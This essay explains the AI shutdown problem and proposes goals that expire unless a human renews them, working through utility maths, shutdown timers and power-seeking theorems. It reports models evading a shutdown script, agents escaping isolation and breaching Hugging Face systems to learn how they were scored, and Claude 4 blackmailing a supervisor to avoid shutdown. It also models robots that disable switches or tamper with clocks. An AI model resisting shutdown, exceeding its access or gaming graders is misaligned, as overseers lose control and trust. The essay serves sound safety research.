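# AI goals that expire unless a human renews them

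## Why an agent may resist being stopped, and what a required renewal changes

An expiring goal is a goal that an AI agent pursues for a limited period and then drops unless a human tells it to continue. An agent here is a system that acts as well as answers, for example by planning, running code, opening files, sending messages or moving a robot arm. The usual way to control such a system is a stop button, which leaves the agent running until somebody halts it. With an expiring goal, the agent has authority to act only until a deadline, such as six o'clock this evening, and then stops unless someone has told it to carry on. Each renewal starts a new period.

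Expiring goals attract interest because an agent that is good at pursuing a goal may have a reason to keep people away from its stop button.

### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard example in 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot deliver the coffee once someone has switched it off. It doesn't need a built-in fear of death. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) reprints a longer version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which extends the point to curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi, and "more or less any definite objective".

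Utility is the number a goal assigns to a course of events. In this example it is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. An optimiser is an agent that picks the available action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody in the corridor switches the robot off, and that otherwise the coffee certainly arrives. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 0.9, and disabling it first raises that to 1. Even if disabling the switch takes time and brings a 4% risk that the café closes, that option has an expected utility of 0.96, so the optimiser takes it.

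The general form is short. Let *V*(on) be the utility the agent expects if it keeps running and *V*(off) the utility it expects if someone shuts it down. An action that lowers the probability of shutdown from *g* to *f* then raises the agent's score by

(*g* − *f*) × (*V*(on) − *V*(off)).

An agent's incentive to resist being stopped depends only on whether it expects to score more by running than by being off, and for most goals one can think of, it does. If shutdown serves its goal better, the agent gains by getting someone to shut it down. It is indifferent only when the two expected scores are equal. The same reasoning applies to money, influence and security, which help with almost any goal, and researchers call the pursuit of them power-seeking.

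### The shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out the trivial solution of an agent that never resists because it never does anything. The problem arises with agents that know humans could turn them off and have some means of interfering. Thornley's example of an agent that lacks both, and so poses no problem, is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

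Thornley then proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than the optimiser above, though they still assume, among other things, consistent preferences and no special dislike of tampering with the button. The first shows that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second shows that agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that agents patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

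An expiring goal could weaken a patient agent's reason to resist being stopped, because outcomes after the deadline don't count towards the goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that "myopic" systems, which optimise over a short horizon, could in principle avoid the drive to preserve themselves and acquire resources, at least to some degree.

Accepting shutdown is one part of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept, and not undermine, human attempts to correct it or shut it down. The standard definition comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Under this definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' control even as it builds new systems. These new systems are successors, meaning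 agents that the original one builds, starts or instructs and that may outlive it.

Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by correcting its utility function so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. This agent does shut down on command, but it won't spend any resources to make its successors do the same, and it can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. They left open whether any utility function meets all their requirements.

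Eleven years later, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still counts stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. Russell proposes keeping the machine unsure of what people value. In the off-switch game, a model he published with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel, the robot treats a human reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to do something wrong, so it benefits from leaving the switch working. This holds only while the human is the robot's best source of that information. If the robot has another source, *The Veto Variable* notes, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide afterwards. In a later post, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Conitzer explores an agent whose main goal is to be shut down and which does useful work only because it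 cannot reach the switch. Such an agent might cause harm to get itself switched off.

Researchers disagree about how far this describes real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the inference that an agent with almost any goal would resist being stopped. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it found on the pavement, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. In the terms used above, the request itself can make *V*(off) greater than *V*(on).

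The experimental evidence is mixed too. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These were mostly 2025 models working on a harmless task with conflicting instructions. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) recounts a more recent episode outside a toy setting, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test in July 2026, supposedly isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and reached the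 open internet. Of these, 700 compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how an automated scorer graded them. The episode is evidence of agents defeating controls that stood between them and a score, which is close to the coffee robot's situation, though nobody had ordered these agents to shut down.

Thorstad's objection limits the claim. An intelligent agent need not resist being stopped, since resistance depends on what else the agent cares about. But developers cannot yet directly determine what a trained model cares about, so a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent deferring to humans would be worth having.

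### When silence means stop

An agent with a stop button continues unless someone presses it, even if the human is asleep, busy, deceived or unaware that anything is wrong. Perez gives an example from ordinary machinery. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A marked stop button beside them would have worked, but no one pressed it until a transit employee halted the escalator. He died ten days later. The European Union's AI Act also relies on continuing as the default when it requires that humans be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or something similar.

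When an agent needs a renewal to continue, silence means "stop". Perez found the same principle in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, in its instructions on detonators, small explosive charges that a guard clipped to the rail behind a stalled train. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal.

Requiring renewal also changes what an uncooperative agent must do to keep running. An agent with a stop button runs until a human presses it, so distracting or delaying the human is enough. If its goal expires by default, the agent has to earn a renewal, coax someone into giving one or forge it. Its incentive to keep running may be just as strong as before. The drawback is that an agent doing good work also stops if nobody renews its goal.

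The best-known machine of this kind is the dead man's switch, which stops a train, a lawn mower or a chainsaw when its operator lets go. On many European railways, holding on is not enough, and the driver must also release a pedal briefly after every 30 seconds of holding it down, or the train brakes. American locomotives carry an alerter, which sounds a warning if the driver has done nothing for a while and then applies the brakes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets this interval, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, with a tolerance of ten seconds. That gives 40 seconds at 60 miles per hour and 80 seconds at 30. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the rule in effect fixes how far it may travel without any action by the driver. Below 20 miles per hour, a flat interval of roughly two minutes applies. Crews must also test the alerter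 before leaving an initial terminal, by letting it run out and checking that the brakes come on.

Even so, a dead man's switch works only if the signal that resets it is reliable. Near Waterfall in New South Wales in 2003, a driver had a heart attack, the dead man's brake failed to stop the train, and seven people died when it derailed. The trade publication ISHN reports that US accident investigators found a less obvious weakness in alerters, which a driver can reset with inputs that do not show continuing attention.

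### Cutoff, expiry and renewal

A capable agent, unlike a locomotive with a dead-man's pedal, might have an interest in keeping itself running, so it helps to separate three things that discussions of time limits tend to conflate.

A cutoff is a device outside the agent that ends its activity, such as a timer on the power supply or a password that stops working at ten o'clock. It doesn't change the agent's goal. If a timer cuts a coffee robot's power at ten, the robot would still score a point for coffee delivered at five past, so it has a reason to look for a battery.

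If the goal itself expires, so that only coffee delivered by ten counts, the robot has nothing to gain from that battery after ten. Before ten, it has the same reason to guard its off switch as it would without a deadline. The goal also gives it no positive reason to shut down at the deadline unless the designer adds one, such as the penalty for still being on that a formal shutdown timer uses.

A renewal is an instruction from a human that authorises the agent to continue for a further period. It cannot come from a timer or a goal. The renewer is the person or panel with the authority to give it. If no renewal comes, the agent's authority lapses and the agent stops.

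A cutoff, an expiring goal and a required renewal can each occur without the others. A dead man's switch combines a cutoff with continual renewal and involves no goal. A one-off errand with a deadline has expiry but no renewal. An agent with an open-ended goal and a monthly permit needs renewal, but its goal doesn't expire. This combination is awkward because everything the agent could achieve in later months depends on the next permit. In the full proposal, the goal itself ends at the deadline, and a human decides whether to renew it for the next period. A cutoff can serve as a backup in case the goal is not what its designers think it is.

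### Genies and tasks

The idea of an AI that does a limited job and then waits for further orders goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which sorts advanced AI into castes. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises them, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns. This is partly because a genie is defined as waiting, without any explanation of why an optimiser would wait.

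Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, and others developed the genie into task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better). The entry *Task-directed AGI* in Arbital, an online reference work, describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Proponents hoped that people would find it easier to specify one safe task than everything they value, and that people could look at the results between orders. A companion entry, *Task (AI goal)*, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort.

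A time limit does not limit effort, so effort needs its own limit. The entry takes the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and supposes that Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron before 1 p.m. Its utility is 1, the maximum, if the cauldron is at least 90% full. After filling the cauldron, the broomstick still isn't quite certain that it has succeeded, since its cameras might be faulty, and each extra bucket slightly raises the probability of success. So it keeps pouring and floods the workshop before 1 p.m. The suggested fix is to let the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, which removes the reward for the extra buckets.

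An agent with an expiring goal stops when its time is up, whether or not it has finished, while a genie stops when it has carried out its command. Both need a human to start the next period of work, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano criticized this requirement in a discussion beneath the Arbital entry. He argued that a genie requires human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision. People would need AI help to make those decisions, the AIs helping them would need human decisions too, and the demand for human effort could grow exponentially. He preferred an agent that predicts what instruction a human would give and acts on the prediction. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people that well is probably much harder than building a cautious genie that can make a burrito when asked.

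For expiring goals, the strength of Christiano's objection depends on the time between renewals. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a daily check-in would probably be a small burden if the machine did an enormous amount of work in between, whereas a human who had to understand every internal decision would slow everything down. A longer period requires less human attention but gives the agent more time in which resisting shutdown could serve its goal.

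## How to write a goal that ends at a deadline

The agent's goal has to end when the period does, however long that is. In the standard mathematics of AI agents, goals don't end. For example, an agent earns the same reward for delivering a cup of coffee at any time, apart from a discount for delay, so it can usually gain more reward by carrying on. A designer can change this by making the reward depend on the time.

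### Putting reward on a clock

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the agent finds the world in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and earns a reward *R*(*s*, *a*). A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and an optimiser follows the policy with the highest expected total reward.

In a goal that expires, the reward also depends on the step *t*, so it becomes *R*(*t*, *s*, *a*). A robot that hands over a cup of coffee might earn 1 at any step before ten o'clock and 0 at any later one. The designer also fixes *T*, the number of steps the goal covers. The pair (*T*, *R*) is called a time-bounded utility function. It scores a course of events by adding up the rewards within its length:

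*U* = sum of *R*(*t*, *s*, *a*) over the steps *t* = 0, 1, …, *T* − 1.

The sum leaves out step *T* and everything after it. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) shows another way to write the same ending. The designer leaves the reward alone and sets the discount rate, the factor that scales down a reward for each step of delay, to zero at the deadline. These factors multiply, so a single zero reduces all later rewards to zero.

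The agent must also know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task with a time limit as a stack of copies of the same world, one for each step. An agent that can't see the remaining time can't tell the copies apart. In the paper's simplest example, the agent starts in a safe state and can jump once into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, and every step in the trap after that earns −1. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last possible moment. The agent can learn this only if it sees the remaining time; otherwise it can do no better than stay where it is. Including the time takes more memory, because a table of what to do in each state needs a separate copy for every step.

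### Why discounting is not a deadline

Exponential discounting is the usual way to make an agent give later rewards less weight. It multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay. The table compares a factor of 0.99 with a deadline at step 600.

| Step at which the reward arrives | Weight with a discount of 0.99 per step | Weight with a deadline at step 600 |
|---|---|---|
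| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 599 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.0024 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0 |

A large enough prize can make up for a weight as small as 0.00004. At step 1,000, a prize of 25,000 is worth slightly more to this agent than a reward of 1 now. If the prize grows by 2% a step, the agent always gains by waiting, because 1.02 × 0.99 is more than 1. After a deadline the weight is exactly zero, so a prize of any size is worth nothing to the agent.

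Capping the rewards makes discounting work more like a deadline. If no step can earn more than 1, everything from step 1,000 onwards is worth at most 0.0043 in total. But a discount steep enough to make the agent ignore the evening would also make it neglect the afternoon, when it is supposed to work. A cup of coffee at step 599 counts for less than 1% of what it would at the start, and a cup at step 600 counts for almost the same as one at step 599.

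*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions a common justification for exponential discounting, which assumes that the agent has a fixed chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, that chance is 1%, so the agent expects to last about 100 steps. But it could last 1,000 or a million, so those later steps always keep some weight.

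Other schemes can make an agent abandon its own plans, which is one reason to be wary of them. If the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only scheme that avoids this. Lattimore and Hutter also allow the weights to depend on the date, and prove that an agent's plans stay consistent exactly when, at every later moment, its weights for the remaining steps are proportional to the original ones. A fixed deadline meets this condition. At step 300, the weights for steps 300 to 599 are still 1, and those for later steps are still 0.

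A goal with a rolling horizon, under which the agent always cares about a fixed number of steps ahead, never expires. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows slightly with each step of waiting. An agent that looks two steps ahead decides to wait one step and collect a reward of 2/3. At the next step it looks two steps ahead again and decides to wait once more, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An expiring goal should therefore end at a fixed time, such as six o'clock, because "the next ten minutes" never runs out if the agent keeps counting from the present.

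### Joining two goals end to end

A designer can join time-bounded goals in sequence. Joining (*T*₁, *R*₁) to (*T*₂, *R*₂) gives a goal of length *T*₁ + *T*₂. Its reward at step *t* is *R*₁(*t*, *s*, *a*) while *t* is below *T*₁, and *R*₂(*t* − *T*₁, *s*, *a*) from then on. If a robot serves coffee for 600 steps and then washes up for 300, the joined goal lasts 900 steps, and its reward at step 700 is the washing-up goal's reward at step 100. Longer chains work the same way, and the result is the same whichever adjacent pair the designer joins first.

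The score of a joined goal also splits cleanly. If *h*₁ is what happens first and *h*₂ is what happens next, then, starting from step *t*,

*U*(*t*, *h*₁ then *h*₂) = *U*(*t*, *h*₁) + *U*(*t* + length of *h*₁, *h*₂).

Once *h*₁ is over, its score is fixed, so the agent ranks its remaining options as it would have at the start, which isn't guaranteed with a rolling horizon.

An agent with a joined goal plans for both parts from the first step. The robot might serve one coffee fewer so that it can start washing up with an empty sink. (Armstrong and O'Rourke's indifference methods are meant to produce something harder, an agent that behaves before the change as if no change were coming.) If a designer wrote a year of monthly renewal periods into one joined goal, the agent would plan for December from January onwards. To keep the periods separate, the renewer has to supply each new goal, which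 must not already be part of the current one.

### When nothing counts after the deadline

The simplest expiring goal is the pair (*T*, *R*) with nothing added. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a fixed deadline in much this way. It treats the deadline mainly as a constraint on the utility function, rather than as part of the agent's surroundings, so actions after the deadline have no effect on utility. The paper contrasts this with a fixed cost per unit of time, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. Under a running cost, a good enough result can still justify finishing late.

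A deadline affects what the agent does beforehand. Russell and Subramanian describe a machine that can choose between decision procedures of different speeds. Suppose one takes two seconds and scores 0.2, another takes five and scores 0.5, and a third takes seven and scores 0.7. If the deadline is at six seconds, the five-second procedure is best, because the seven-second one would finish too late to count.

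Agents also take more risks as the end approaches. Pardo and colleagues trained agents to drive in a queue of cars towards an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue gave an agent a 50% chance of moving up a place. Overtaking raised that to 80% but carried a 10% chance of a crash that ended the run. The agent that could see the remaining time decided whether to overtake based on the time and distance left. In another task, a simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forwards in its last moments to gain some distance. The fall carried no penalty because the robot's time was up.

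When a goal of this kind reaches its deadline, switching off, standing idle and serving more coffee all add zero to the score, so what the agent does depends on how its program happens to break ties.

### The shutdown timer

A shutdown timer gives the agent a reason to stop by joining a second, very short goal to the first. The second goal lasts one step. It pays 0 if the agent is off and charges a penalty *K* if it is still on. To choose *K*, the designer needs to know the lowest and highest rewards that the main task can pay at a single step, *r*(min) and *r*(max). Then

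*K* = *C* × *T* × (*r*(max) − *r*(min)).

The part after *C* is the most that any behaviour during the period could gain over any other. The designer picks *C*, which must be greater than 1. If some policy is certain to have the agent off by the deadline, an optimal agent will be off by then with probability at least 1 − 1/*C*.

Suppose the coffee robot has a shift of 600 one-second steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and the designer sets *C* at 100. The largest possible gain is 600, so the penalty is 60,000 and the bound is 99%. A policy that serves coffee perfectly but has only a 98% chance of being off in time has an expected utility of 600 − 0.02 × 60,000 = −600. A policy that serves no coffee but is certain to be off in time scores 0, so the first policy can't be optimal. The two would tie if the first had a 99% chance of being off in time.

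The general proof follows the same steps. Let a policy have the agent off at the deadline with probability *p*.

1. The task pays this policy at most *T* × *r*(max), and the expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × *K*. Its expected utility is therefore at most *T* × *r*(max) − (1 − *p*) × *K*.
2. If *p* is below 1 − 1/*C*, then the expected penalty is more than *K*/*C*, which equals *T* × (*r*(max) − *r*(min)).
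3. The policy's expected utility is then less than *T* × *r*(min).
4. A policy that is certain to shut down pays no penalty and earns at least *T* × *r*(min), so it scores higher.

The 99% is a worst case, in which the agent has to give up its whole task to be sure of shutting down. Usually it gives up much less. If the robot has to give up one second of work to be certain, it can gain at most 1 by taking a risk, so it will accept at most a 1 in 60,000 chance of incurring the penalty.

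The bound holds only if the rewards have a known limit. If the robot could earn a million from one customer, a penalty of 60,000 would not deter it. Longer shifts also need larger penalties. For the same bound, a shift of 1,200 steps needs a penalty of 120,000.

The argument assumes that some policy shuts down with certainty, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. If the most reliable policy shuts down with probability *q*, the bound becomes *q* − 1/*C*, so a 99.9% reliable off switch lowers the robot's bound from 99% to 98.9%. That loss is small, but an agent that can never be sure it will be off may have a reason to keep trying to become more certain.

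The timer solves an easier problem than the shutdown button that Soares and colleagues studied, because the robot has no human decision to influence. The change from serving coffee to being off comes at step 600 whatever the robot does. This also means that nobody can use the timer to stop it at step 300.

Designers can also penalise an agent from the start for being on. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier construction in which every state has a negative reward except the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent that knows its environment goes to the shutdown state. Like Conitzer's agent, whose main goal is to be off, it does useful work only if something prevents it from shutting down sooner. The shutdown timer delays the penalty until the deadline, so the agent is free to work before then.

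### Working backwards from the deadline

To find the best policy for a goal with a deadline, one can start at the end. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard method, which uses the finite-horizon Bellman equation. Let *V*(*t*, *s*) be the highest expected score the agent can still earn from state *s* at step *t*. Then

*V*(*t*, *s*) = the maximum over actions *a* of { *R*(*t*, *s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*t* + 1, *s*′)] },

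where *s*′ is the next state, E stands for the average over the states that might come next, and *V* is zero after the last step. In words, the best score available now comes from the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected best score afterwards. The total is always finite, so the equation needs no discount. For a goal without an end, the usual version has the same unknown *V* on both sides and includes a discount factor to keep the total finite. With a deadline, the last value is known and the others follow from it one by one.

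Suppose the robot with the shutdown timer earns 1 for each step of work, and that switching off takes one step, earns nothing and is permanent. At step 600, being on is worth −60,000 and being off is worth 0. At step 599, working would therefore lead to a total of −59,999, while switching off gives 0, so the robot switches off. At step 598, it can earn 1 by working for one more step before switching off. Each earlier step adds another 1. The best policy is therefore to work for 599 steps and then switch off, for a total of 599.

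If the off switch fails one time in ten, the robot has to leave time for several attempts. At step 599, with one attempt left, its expected score is −6,000. Each additional attempt divides the expected loss by ten, so with five attempts left the loss is 0.6, which is less than the reward for a step of work. The robot therefore works until step 595 and then starts trying to switch off. Its chance of still being on at the deadline is 1 in 100,000, far below the 1% that the bound allows. Multiplying the penalty by 100,000 would add only five more attempts.

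Without the penalty, being on and being off are both worth 0 at step 600, so the robot also works during step 599. After that, all its options are worth the same.

This calculation requires a complete description of the world. Learning algorithms instead estimate the values from experience, with the time as an extra input. A trained model's goal may differ from the one in the equation.

### Why the agent leaves its clock and its goal alone

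Suppose the robot could turn its clock back an hour. It would then still be serving coffee at the real deadline, because its clock would show time remaining. An optimiser judges this plan by its current goal, which gives a penalty of 60,000 for being on at step 600. Deleting the penalty from its own program would score just as badly. The altered robot would have no penalty for being on, but the robot makes the decision before the change, while its goal still includes the penalty.

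The argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. The first judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment, so it does best by giving itself a goal that gives every outcome the maximum score. The second ignores how changing itself will affect what it does later, so it is indifferent to such changes and might damage itself by accident. The third predicts the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this third agent starts out optimal, it will only make changes that keep its behaviour optimal by its original goal. Their utility function takes the whole history so far as input, so it can depend on how long the agent has been running.

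Hibbard (2011) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting. His proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can't read or rewrite the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues do not make the last assumption.

Neither result rules out an agent tampering with the information its goal depends on. Everitt and colleagues make this point about a chess-playing agent that keeps its goal but alters the chessboard program to report wins. An agent whose goal has a deadline could tamper with its clock in the same way. If the penalty applies when the clock reads 600, the robot does gain by turning the clock back so that it never reads 600. The *t* in the reward function therefore has to stand for the actual time, as best the agent can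 estimate it.

Hibbard's proposal, which has this form, defines utility over the agent's learned model of the world, so the agent does better when its model is accurate. In one of his small examples, an agent that keeps watching its surroundings scores 0.875 on average, and one that feeds itself invented observations scores 0.5. A robot with such a goal and a shutdown timer would have reason to keep a reliable clock, since it could lose 60,000 by mistaking the time.

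An agent's current goal gives it a reason to protect only what that goal covers. If nothing counts after ten o'clock, the robot has no reason to adopt or avoid a new goal that takes effect at 10:01. A one-step timer has a similar gap, because a robot that is off at step 600 and restarts at step 601 incurs no penalty. The designer can lengthen the second goal to 1,000 steps and apply the penalty at each one. As long as some policy is certain to keep the robot off throughout, the 99% bound then applies to the whole period, and nothing counts from step 1,600 onwards.

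## What a deadline prevents and what it leaves open

An optimiser has more reason to resist shutdown when it would lose more by stopping, and that loss can be enormous if its goal never ends. Suppose a coffee robot could serve ten billion more cups, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will switch it off today. Its expected loss is 10,000 cups, so it would give up serving 9,999 cups to remove the risk. If its goal ends at six o'clock and it has 100 cups left to serve, the same risk gives an expected loss of a ten-thousandth of a cup. The robot then has reason to seek power only if it can gain and use that power before six.

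### The laundry robot

A robot might have the goal of folding laundry for only the next ten minutes. If taking over the world would take at least a day, the robot has no reason to start, because its goal would expire before the takeover could help it fold any laundry.

Gaining a smaller amount of power may still improve the robot's expected score. Suppose it could lock the laundry-room door in two minutes, after which nobody could stop it. It would then fold eight shirts instead of ten. If it leaves the door alone and has a probability *p* of being stopped early and scoring zero, its expected score is 10 × (1 − *p*). Locking the door is the better plan when *p* is above 20%.

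That figure applies when the stop comes at the worst time for the robot. If the stop were equally likely to come at any moment, the robot would lose five shirts on average, and the stop might come before the robot had locked the door. The threshold would then rise to about 59%.

With the worst timing, the threshold is the time the robot needs to secure itself divided by the length of the period, so longer periods quickly weaken the protection.

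| Length of the period | Chance of an early stop that justifies 2 minutes of securing itself | Chance that justifies a takeover lasting a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% | None |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | None |
| 30 days | 0.005% | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 0.0004% | 0.27% |
| No deadline, no discounting | Any chance above zero | Any chance above zero |

Power can also speed up the work. If the robot spent its two minutes taking a neighbour's folding machine and then worked twice as fast, it would fold sixteen shirts, so the theft would help even if nobody would have stopped the robot. A diversion also takes no time away from folding if the robot finishes early. With no shirts left to fold and four minutes to go, it loses nothing by guarding the pile against a very unlikely thief.

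A deadline also limits what people can use the agent for. Curing a disease may take years, and a period that long may give the agent enough time to seize control of whatever would help it succeed.

These arguments apply only if the goal itself ends. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. As Thorstad describes the experiment, nothing made the model's goal end at the time of the shutdown.

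### What the power-seeking theorems assume about time

The best-known theorems on power-seeking concern agents without a deadline. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The agent in the paper follows an endless path through a finite set of states. In one result, it maximises its average reward along this path. A finite delay doesn't change that average, so the agent can spend any finite amount of time gaining power without lowering it.

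An agent's incentive to seek power depends on its patience. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the extent to which an action seeks power varies with the discount rate, and short-sighted agents may tend to gather short-term power while far-sighted ones gather long-term power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a "critical patience level" above which misaligned agents choose to confront humans, given some chance of shutdown and a finite penalty for confrontation.

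Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, faces a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, and can remove that risk through a confrontation that reduces its total reward by 10. Confrontation is worthwhile if the agent's future reward is worth more than 1,000. Without a deadline, this is true for any discount factor above 0.999. With a deadline 600 steps away, the future reward is worth at most 600, so confrontation isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

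Krakovna and Kramar extended the argument to goals that agents learn in training. Thorstad explains their theorem by starting with a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, shutdown becomes a worse choice, provided the agent discounts the future little enough. A deadline weakens this argument by limiting how many times the agent can return. Thorstad's own objection is to the theorem's assumption that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

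A deadline offers less protection against the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which does not assume an endless future. Tarsney uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over the final outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. When one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose the position that offers more. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because a destroyed agent has only one distribution available, and a surviving agent could typically get the same one by doing nothing.

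"Randomly generated" means, among other things, that no outcome is more likely than another to receive a high score. A goal that expires at six o'clock violates this condition for later events, because two outcomes that differ only after six always score the same. But the theorem can still apply if the outcomes are the possible histories up to six o'clock, so a robot with ten minutes to work may still take actions that widen its choices during those ten minutes.

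Tarsney also proves that ranking many positions by power requires knowing more about the agent's goals. He concludes that the argument predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A short renewal period reduces that chance.

*The Veto Variable* makes the related argument that the possibility of human override lowers an agent's expected score if the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. The argument doesn't apply to agents that plan less far ahead than their goal requires, because they never take the override into account. Having a goal that expires doesn't by itself exempt an agent. The laundry robot plans ten minutes ahead and its goal takes ten minutes, so the argument still applies to it.

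The deadline does reduce the loss an override can cause. In the paper, the expected loss is *v* × *L*, where *v* is the probability of intervention and *L* is the resulting loss. For the laundry robot, *L* is at most ten shirts, which gives the 20% threshold again if the lock is certain to hold. If the lock holds only half the time, the threshold rises to a third.

The paper also tested whether eight leading models could work out this incentive from its premises, which included a goal that requires continued operation and a standing human override. In 60 of 79 answers, the models concluded that the agent would have reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. This is evidence that current models can follow the reasoning, but not that they are inclined to act on it. The same reasoning would still apply to the time remaining before a deadline.

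### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a capable agent that, under certain assumptions, eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent, called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), tries to maximise only the reward from its current episode, which has a fixed number of steps.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for any remaining steps. An operator must start the next episode, so each one needs something like a renewal.

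During an episode, the agent can't affect the outside world. It could persuade the operator to do something there later, but by then all the rewards for the episode are fixed, so gaining power outside wouldn't increase them.

BoMAI also has to believe this, and it learns its model of the world from experience. It might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes this number. Experience can't rule this out if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a lower starting probability to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it makes the episode's rewards depend on the agent's effects outside than if it treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

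BoMAI provably performs at least as well, eventually, as a human mentor who chooses its actions while it explores. It consults the mentor less and less often. The safety theorem shows that as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model of the world gives it no reason to influence the outside world to increase its current reward.

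The theorem doesn't specify when that episode comes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

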